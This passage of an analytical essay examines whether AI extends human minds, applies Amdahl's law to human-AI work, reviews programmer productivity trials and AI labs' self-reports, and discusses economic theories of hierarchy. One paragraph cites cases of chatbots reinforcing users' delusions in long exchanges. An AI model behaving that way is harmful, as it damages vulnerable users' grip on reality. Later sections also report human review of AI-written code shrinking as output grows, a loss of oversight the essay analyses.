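Some people, such as a programmer who keeps an assistant open all day, use AI as constantly as Otto uses his notebook, at least in one part of their lives. Most people rely on it far less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31% of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Even that is much less reliance than Otto's, since he hardly ever acts without his notebook.

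An assistant on a phone is easy to consult, but the user has to phrase a question and, unlike Otto, may get a different answer tomorrow. The slowness of typing and reading doesn't disqualify the assistant from being part of the user's mind, because Clark and Chalmers's theory allows parts of one mind to exchange information slowly. They imagine a woman called Lucy whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and they say that she still believes what is stored there.

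The comparison fails on automatic trust, because Otto doesn't check his notebook but a sensible user does check a language model. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated confidence clusters between 80% and 100% whether or not their answers are right. They conclude that, strictly, a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Only a careless user meets the condition of automatic trust, so the version of premise 1 that rests on Otto needs premise 5 (reliability) to make it safe.

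The fourth condition mostly fails as well. Otto wrote his entries himself, whereas an assistant composes answers that its user has never seen. One could drop this condition, but the philosopher Robert Rupert has pointed out that people would then count as believing far too much. Anyone with an assistant would believe the boiling point of every compound it could report, even before asking. If the condition stays, endorsement in the head has a special status, and the notebook begins to look like a tool again.

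The best candidate is therefore an assistant that stores the user's own notes and returns them unaltered, which makes it a better notebook. But the bold claims about hybrid minds concern the new material that an assistant produces, and this material meets the last two conditions least well.

### The ship's crew as the unit

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation teams on naval ships, drew the boundary differently. On a ship near land, some sailors take the bearings of landmarks, another records them, and another plots them on a chart to find the ship's position. As *Cognitive Workspace* (2025) summarises his view, the navigation comes from the crew, their instruments and their charts working together, not from any single mind. Hutchins called this *distributed cognition*. According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, the extended mind thesis concerns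 when a resource belongs to one individual's thinking, while distributed cognition concerns how the work is shared among people, objects and established practices.

This makes premise 1 much easier to accept. A ship's bridge crew counts as a system even if its members don't automatically trust each other, and so do a person and a chatbot once they work on the same task. The combined system defined earlier is a unit of this kind. But this gives little support to the hope of escaping hierarchy. A naval crew has ranks, logs and standing procedures, and on Hutchins's approach these are part of how the ship navigates. The crew also has to wait for the bearings before it can plot a position, and drawing a wider boundary around the system doesn't remove that wait.

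### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer they give on Clark's behalf is "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They object that he infers from a close connection between two things that one is part of the other, an error they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. For instance, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle but aren't part of it.

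Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve representations with a meaning of their own. Ink in a notebook means something only because people have agreed on what the marks stand for, so the notebook doesn't qualify. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive, and that theirs is one candidate.

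A language model is a harder case for Adams and Aizawa than a notebook, because philosophers dispute whether anything inside a model has meaning of its own. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They observed that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while phones, computers and digital cameras can't, but phones now do both. They could fairly reply that a phone can do the same job as a brain without doing it in the same way.

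Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. Their joke proves less than it seems to, because no single nerve cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet nerve cells are part of what does. Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They suggest that thinking spreads across a connected system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. A person and a chatbot would seldom pass that test today, because the person, not the chatbot, has to answer for a wrong statement.

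Rupert's objection is more damaging, because he grants nearly everything that makes the extended mind attractive. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he compares the thesis with a more cautious one, *embedded cognition*, which holds that human thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but happens inside the person. He also points to differences between notebooks and memory. People who have learned one set of word pairs find it harder to learn a second set that pairs the same words differently, but writing the new pairs in a notebook is no harder than writing the old ones. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, Rupert thinks the orthodox view can accommodate whatever is appealing about the extended mind.

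Clark and Chalmers had already appealed to simplicity in reply. Explaining Otto's actions by his beliefs about his notebook adds the same step every time, and they think this step is as unnecessary as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. Other defenders drop the comparison with memory. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who think a tool may extend the mind by doing something the brain does badly or not at all. This view suits AI better than parity does, and it weakens the objection from differences.

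The dispute between Rupert and Clark is unresolved, but they agree that Otto finds the museum with his notebook and would be lost without it, and that agreement is what matters for premise 1. They interpret the same behaviour differently, and neither interpretation predicts that he will get there sooner.

### The debate over language models

Clark applied his thesis to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he regards AI systems as possible parts of an extended mind, but calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep these systems from damaging a person's thinking. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, quotes him as expecting people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI, provided the information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. His position is much more guarded than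 that of the recent essays on hybrid minds.

*Hallucinating with AI* treats some cases of "AI psychosis", in which a user develops delusions over long exchanges with a chatbot, as delusions distributed between the user and the chatbot. If this is right, a person and an AI can form a closely knit system that is worse at telling what is true than the person was before.

Others have looked for a category between tool and mind. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. An example might be a writer who chooses to keep a suggested ending to her sentence, though she hadn't planned those words.

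*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that AI should count as part of its user's thinking, and even of the self, because it influences what people notice and which options they consider before they begin to deliberate. The paper concludes that constraining the AI as an outside agent can't make it safe, and that safety has to come from designing how person and AI regulate each other. It answers the objection that an AI has no intentions to share by saying that its framework concerns the effects of the interaction, regardless of what happens inside the AI.

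They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework, and that the two-way integration it assumes may hold only with sustained use or for certain tasks. Their examples, such as listeners who accept a music service's yearly summary as self-knowledge, show that software influences how people see themselves. But influence alone doesn't make software part of a person's mind, since newspapers and horoscopes also influence their readers without becoming part of them.

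### One task under two descriptions

Timings from Tetris help show what difference the boundary of a mind makes. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose work Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that mentally rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, with 200 for selecting the button and 100 for the rotation.

The player sees the shape turned 300 milliseconds after she presses the button, whether she counts as a person using a tool or she and the button count as one extended mind. If she misjudges the gap one time in ten, so does the extended mind. Pressing the button saves her 700 milliseconds regardless of which philosopher is right.

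Much the same is true of memory. A proponent could say that the limit of about seven items applies to Otto's brain, but that Otto includes a notebook that holds thousands. That is a perfectly good way to describe him, but Otto could use the notebook to find the museum from the day he started it, whether or not anyone counted it as part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He goes to the wrong street whether we say that his extended mind contains a false belief, as they do, or only that his note is wrong, as Rupert would.

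If a person and an AI count as one mind, communication between them counts as thought. Clark and Chalmers say that, from the standpoint of the whole system, information passing from notebook to brain is more like information flow within the brain, and isn't perception at all. Reading an assistant's reply would then be closer to remembering than to being told something. Reading a 1,000-word reply at 250 words a minute would still take four minutes.

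The boundary does affect credit and blame. Suppose a doctor copies a wrong dose from an assistant. If the assistant is a tool, she relied on faulty equipment, and the company that supplied it may share the blame. If it is part of her mind, the mistake looks more like a lapse of memory, which is hers alone. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A company that deleted a user's stored conversations would then have done something closer to injuring her than to losing her files. (Credit for discoveries raises similar questions.)

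Clark and Chalmers argue that their wider view of the mind is more than a choice of words because it changes how scientists investigate thinking. They have a point, since a researcher who treats the person and the AI as one unit will time them together, and may notice delays between them that a study of the person alone would miss. The choice of unit can affect what researchers measure, but it doesn't change the result of a given measurement.

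### When closer coupling does change the result

Proponents can reply that whether a person and an AI count as one mind is connected to how well they work together. Someone who works with the same assistant every day learns what to ask it and when to doubt it, and the assistant stores her preferences. Such a pair may well do better than a stranger with a fresh chat. If that closeness is what makes them one mind, then being one mind improves the work.

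Studies of AI systems without people support the first half of this. *The Library Theorem* (2026) examines a language model with an indexed store of files, which it treats as a single extended system, and derives an exponential advantage from the index. However well the model is connected to the store, it gains this advantage only when it consults the store instead of answering from its training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which adding steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. In both cases the improvement came from something the system did differently, and classifying its parts as one system would not have produced it.

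Researchers could test whether closer coupling helps people by giving two randomly chosen groups the same model and the same tasks for a month. One group's assistant would keep its memory of them, and the other's would start each day without it. If the first group finished faster or made fewer errors, the closer coupling would be the reason. Rupert could accept that result without changing his mind, since practice with a tool usually helps. Faster or more accurate work also would not show by itself that a limit on human thinking had gone.

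Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring coupling itself by *mutual information*, which is how much one can tell about the person's decisions from the AI's and vice versa. This would help describe a pair, but it doesn't measure how well the pair performs. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, says yes half the time and is right 80% of the time. A person who always copies the AI and a person who always gives the opposite answer both share one bit of information with it per question, the maximum, but the first is right 80% of the time and the second only 20%.

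Closer coupling can also make the results worse, particularly if it means trusting the AI as Otto trusts his notebook. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and a user who spends a minute checking each one catches four of the errors. A user who trusts every answer saves 100 minutes but is left with five errors instead of one. The trusting user comes closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions for sharing a mind with the assistant.

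## How much faster does the whole become when one part is fast?

Premise 4 (transfer) is easiest to test when the limit is time. If a person spends a minute checking each of an assistant's answers, the pair can finish at most 60 answers an hour, however fast the assistant writes. But if checking is a small part of what the person used to do, the gain may still be large, and it can be calculated with Amdahl's law.

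### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one day without AI. AI can speed up a share *p* of the work, and it does that share *s* times as fast. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The job therefore takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* days, and the whole is faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − *p*). AI therefore has to take over at least 90% of the work to make a job ten times faster, and at least 99% to make it a hundred times faster.

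The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although his 1967 paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, makes the argument only in words. Amdahl argued against building computers from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", which managed the data and apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even if everything else took no time, such a computer would be only five to seven times as fast.

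Licklider's record of his own working hours gives a human example. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think", decide or learn. Finding information took him much longer than digesting it, and once he had plotted a graph, he saw the answer immediately. With *p* = 0.85, the formula gives the following.

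| Speed-up of the preparation | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times |
| It takes no time at all | 6.7 times |

Making preparation ten times faster saves Licklider a lot of time, but making it ten times faster again saves much less. After the first speedup, the thinking that used to take 15% of his time takes about 64% of the shorter total, so any further gain depends mostly on how fast he thinks.

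Even 6.7 is probably too high. Licklider was the only subject of his study, and his 85% seems to include digesting the information he found, which a machine can make easier but can't do for him. If digesting took 25 of those 85 percentage points, the machine could remove only 60% of the work, and the ceiling would be 2.5.

### When the formula misleads

Amdahl's law applies to a job with fixed steps, but people often change the job once a step becomes fast. Licklider hoped computers would bring about such a change by helping people formulate problems as well as solve them. He expected people to solve many problems faster by trial and error if the computer exposed flaws in their reasoning along the way. That would shorten the thinking time, which is constant in the table. A researcher who can test a hunch in a minute may drop a bad hypothesis that she would otherwise have pursued for a month.

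People may also do more of whatever has become fast. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Gustafson used larger problems on larger machines and reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times on 1,024 processors. These results seemed to break Amdahl's law, which assumes that the problem stays the same size.

Suppose a historian spends an hour deciding what to look for and seven hours reading letters, and an AI can read them 100 times as fast. With the AI, she can finish the same job in 1.07 hours, about 7.5 times as fast. Or she can work the full eight hours and have the AI read for seven of them, covering letters that would have taken her 700 hours. She then does 701 hours' work in eight, about 88 times as fast as she could alone.

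*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains why the two results don't conflict. Gustafson measured the serial part as a share of the time the job takes on the faster machine, while Amdahl's formula requires its share of the original time. The historian's hour of deciding is 1/8 of her day with the AI, but 1/701 of the time the same job would take her alone. With 1/701 as the serial share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 88. But a hundred times as many letters may not be worth a hundred times as much to her, and she may need more than an hour to decide what to do with them.

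Running jobs side by side can increase output without making any one job faster. Suppose a report takes 85 minutes of an AI's time and then 15 minutes of a person's judgement. If the reports are done one after another, one is finished every 100 minutes. With six copies of the AI working on different reports, the person can finish one every 15 minutes. Output is then 6.7 times as high, the same as with a single AI that took no time, though each report still takes at least 100 minutes from start to finish. A seventh copy would add nothing, because the person is already fully busy.

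The formula can also promise too much. Using an AI creates work that wasn't there before, such as writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. If this takes a share *o* of the original time, the speed-up becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *o*),

and the pair is slower than the person alone whenever *o* is larger than the time saved, *p* − *p*/*s*.

### The objection to *Cyborgism*

One critic used Amdahl's law against *Cyborgism*, a forum post that proposed having a person steer a language model to speed up alignment research. The critic saw the person as the serial part, and so expected AI systems that act on their own to overtake any human-AI pair. The critic also thought that the long tail of unusual problems in research would severely limit what the model could contribute, and would have been very surprised if the method made research even 50% faster.

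When *p* is one third, the gain can be at most 50%. So the critic was in effect estimating that a steered model could take over no more than a third of alignment research, even if it worked instantly. Amdahl's law gives no reason to choose a third over Licklider's 85%, so the estimate depends entirely on the argument about unusual problems.

A defender replied that autonomous AI will eventually overtake people who steer it, but that nobody yet knows how far steering can go, so people should build tools that keep them involved for as long as possible. The defender concedes that the person's time still limits the pair, but the reply is reasonable because tools can also reduce the person's share of the work. If a better display of the model's branches cut that share from 15% to 7.5% of the original job, the maximum speedup would double from 6.7 to 13.3 times. The post's aim of avoiding AI systems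 that pursue goals on their own is also a reason to accept a slower method.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

Much of the direct evidence on speed comes from programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given the same complex task. It estimates that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

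A year later METR tested programmers on their own work and got the opposite result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

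Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but a developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have thought the task would take 149 minutes without it. Some developers said that AI made the work less effortful, which may be why it seemed faster.

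Screen recordings show some of the work that AI added. When allowed to use AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. If those shares held across the study, these tasks took about 15 of the 119 minutes, not counting time spent on prompts. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from it. Becker and colleagues warn that people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might gain a lot.

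Those models are long out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero.

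METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took, since they worked on something else while they waited.

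Holding back even one task from a trial can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4%, and one 20-hour task that it reduces to two hours. If she submits only the eight, the trial finds a saving of 4%. Over all nine, her time falls from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of more than half. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. But the full saving counts only if she would have done the 20-hour task without AI. If she would have skipped it, her gain is whatever the task is worth to her, which may be much less than 18 hours of work.

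A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. So the developers had some idea where AI would help, but the measured gains were still modest. In a survey METR published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

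### From written code to finished software

The trials measure how long single tasks take, but a company cares about finished products, and code passes through other people before it becomes part of one. A programmer usually submits changes as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

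It took ten months to come close to the target on that measure. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase happened across the whole company, whether or not a developer used AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting with AI, adjusted for monthly company-wide changes, and estimated that output with AI was 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two other methods gave smaller estimates.

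There is little sign that the developers gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in parts of the code created since 2022 but only 12% in older parts, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller gain in older code fits METR's first trial, whose developers worked on large, old projects.

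Review did not speed up to match. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests with such comments still grew by a factor of about 1.7, slightly more than the number of human reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

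This is close to a direct test of premise 4. AI greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review, but the typical reviewer commented on no more of it than before. The company kept going by letting much of the code skip human review. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer to complete than comparable ones by the same developer, even though the company was completing far more of them. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss defects nobody had noticed yet.

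The same shift appears elsewhere, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", the paper's term for the contributors who automate the most, fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than most people's in early 2024, at about 50%, before these tools were in use.

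In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain further, through to software that users can download. They compared more than 100,000 developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more *commits* (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished software.

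Agents that work alongside the developer show the steepest drop:

| Output | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Some of the drop may come from padding, because agents tend to write longer code than people do. The change in releases also varied widely between tools. Releases rose by 29% among people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly at all among users of the comparable GitHub and OpenAI tools. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code is better or attracts better programmers.

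As a rough check, under Amdahl's law, 2.8 times as many commits would produce 1.3 times as many releases if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release. In that case, even an AI that wrote code instantly would multiply releases by no more than about 1.6.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula. In their model, each stage combines the work that arrives from the stage before with effort at the stage itself. If the incoming work multiplies by *A* and nothing else changes, the stage's output multiplies by

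[*θA^ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage's output depends on incoming work, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra incoming work can make up for a lack of effort. When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with *θ* in place of *p* and *A* in place of *s*. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25. At that value the ceiling is the cube root of Amdahl's, so when *θ* is 85%, the maximum gain is 1.9 times, compared with 6.7 times under Amdahl's law.

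That lower ceiling applies only if people put no more effort into the later stages than before. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, the person can use the hours saved on one job to start the next. Developers can move some of their time from writing code to reviewing it, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, so the true ceiling is probably higher than their formula gives.

Demand is another constraint. The number of new apps has risen in three of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months has not risen in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones. Meanwhile, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers share code, received about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275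 million a week by mid-2026.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But in a September 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of development.

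The two findings are compatible. If writing code made up 40% of the work of developing a model, an AI that wrote all of it instantly would make the whole only 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the work includes reviewing code and choosing what to build. The Next Web reports that human review became the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this an example of Amdahl's law. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change, but people must still judge which problems are worth solving.

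Much of the code may also be additional work, rather than old work done faster. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote at least 80% of it, people wrote at most 20%, which could be up to 1.6 times as much as they wrote before. So the 80% figure doesn't show that Claude now does 80% of the coding people used to do.

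Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code means for a researcher's output at Anthropic (Kwa 2026). He assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is doubtful. In Demirer and colleagues' table, agents multiplied lines of code by about the same factor, 8.4, but releases by only 1.2.

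Even if Kwa is right, a company's pace depends on more than its researchers' output. Suppose researchers' work takes half the time on a project, and waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips takes the other half. Doubling the researchers' speed doesn't shorten the wait, so the project becomes only 1.33 times as fast. Buying more chips might shorten the wait.

OpenAI's research agents still depend on people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

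But over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. iXBT reported that agents completed about 35% of such tasks in a slightly later period. If the rate was the same in both periods, they completed fewer than 18% without help. Both numbers are uncertain because OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, as The Rundown AI points out.

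A short intervention may cause a long delay. Suppose an agent can do in one hour a task that would take a researcher six, but it stops halfway with a question, and she is in a meeting for the next two hours. Her answer takes five minutes, and the task takes just over three hours instead of one. That is still about half the time she would have needed herself, but the agent spends most of it waiting for her. A researcher with several agents can work on another task while one of them runs, but several may need her at once, and she can answer only one at a time.

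More agents may still mean more research. OpenAI found that its researchers each ran more experiments in August than ever before, and that the increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, its coding agent. But the researchers also had substantially more computing power, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the agents.

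## Do hierarchy and institutional friction disappear?

Someone who runs several agents at once is doing a manager's job. She divides up the work, answers the agents' questions and decides which results to keep. The hope that AI will end hierarchy assumes that groups need managers because of human failings. Economists have other explanations for hierarchy, some of which would apply just as well to a group of machines.

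### Why firms have managers

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. A buyer negotiates a contract for each transaction, whereas an employer makes one contract with a worker and then, within limits, tells him what to do. Managing costs money too, and managers make more mistakes as a firm grows. A firm therefore stops growing when organising one more transaction inside it would cost as much as carrying out that transaction on the market.

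Coase pointed out that an invention such as the telephone could make firms either smaller or larger, depending on which of the two costs it reduced more. The same goes for AI. Suppose a job costs $100 to manage inside the firm and $120 to buy outside. If AI cuts the inside cost by a third and the outside cost by half, they become $67 and $60, and the firm should buy the job from a contractor. If AI instead cuts the inside cost by half and the outside cost by a third, they become $50 and $80, and the firm should keep the job in-house. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies similar reasoning to groups of AI agents, where another agent is worth adding only if it brings in more than it costs to run and maintain.

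Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI could not plan everything from the centre. AI is good with recorded information, he says, but much economic knowledge arises only when people act in particular circumstances. Planning inside a firm works because markets outside it supply prices. He expects AI to bring more planning, but not necessarily better planning. His argument is weaker for firms that record every call and message, because an AI can then use what only a branch manager used to know, and stronger for questions such as what customers would pay for something nobody has sold yet. In any case, a central planner would be the top of a hierarchy, so central planning by an AI would not remove hierarchy.

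Herbert Simon's explanation of hierarchy in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) does not depend on human psychology. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one piece, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and makes a watch from ten larger groups. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long per watch. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) The ratio would be the same if the watchmakers were robots. But Simon used "hierarchy" to mean any system made of parts within parts, with or without a boss. His argument is a reason to divide work into modules, regardless of who or what gives the orders.

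*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, also supports the proponents' case. It models a firm where learning is expensive, so most workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the harder ones up to a few experts. The experts are few because each of them has to learn separately. That human limit doesn't apply to an AI model, because a company can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for.

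Suppose 100 workers each face ten questions a day, answer eight and pass two up. An expert can answer 40 questions a day, so the firm needs five experts for the 200 questions passed up. If an AI assistant lets the workers answer 95% of their questions, only 50 reach the experts. But those are the hardest ones, and if each takes three times as long, the firm still needs four experts. It can do without them only if the AI also answers the last 50 and someone can tell whether the answers are right. Even then, the AI has replaced only the experts' knowledge. Approving budgets and settling disputes are separate jobs, which Garicano's model leaves out.

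### A thousand workers

If 1,000 workers, whether people or programs, all talk to one another, they need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 links. In a tree, where every worker except the one at the top reports to one other worker, they need 999.

A defender could reply that programs can maintain more links because they communicate faster. If a program's message took a thousandth of the time a person's takes, half a million links would take no more time than 500 human ones. But the programs also have to read what they receive. If each of 1,000 agents sent a 1,000-token report to all the others, every agent would receive about a million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window before it had done any work. The agents could post their reports on a shared board instead, which would need only 1,000 links. That wouldn't reduce the reading unless a person or program decided which agents needed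 which reports, which is a large part of what managers do.

Trees also introduce errors and delays. If each manager has ten subordinates, a tree of 1,000 has four levels, and a message between two workers at the bottom may have to travel six steps. If 5% of messages go wrong at each step, about a quarter of those that travel all six will arrive wrong or not at all. Everything that passes between the main branches must also go through the top, one item at a time. Faster agents shorten the steps they handle, but a person at the top would still read and decide at human speed.

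### One person with AI against a team of two

The best evidence that AI can replace colleagues comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The published version analyses 791 employees, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who did not know who had used AI then rated the proposals.

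| Who wrote the proposal | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The gain of 0.37 standard deviations amounts to a score about 9.6% higher. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. The assistant seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would have brought, which is consistent with Garicano's model.

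A second person still seemed useful for producing exceptional ideas. Pairs with AI were the only group significantly more likely than the control group to reach the top 10%. Their lead over individuals with AI was less certain, with a p-value of 0.061 (if there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time).

The experiment provides much less evidence about hierarchy. The members of each pair were equals, mostly strangers, and worked together by video for one day. Nobody had to get a budget approved or a product launched, and the best proposals still went to the heads of the business units. Those heads also had more to read because of AI, since people working alone wrote about 886 words with it and 381 without it. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and one of the researchers had previously been a paid consultant to the company.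 The researchers disclose both facts and say they kept full intellectual independence.

### Teams of AI agents

If human failings were the main reason for hierarchy, AI agents should coordinate easily. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In the first kind, the agents worked independently and a program simply joined their answers. In the second, they debated as equals. The third had an orchestrator, an agent that divided up the work and checked the results. The fourth also had an orchestrator, but the other agents could communicate directly with each other. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

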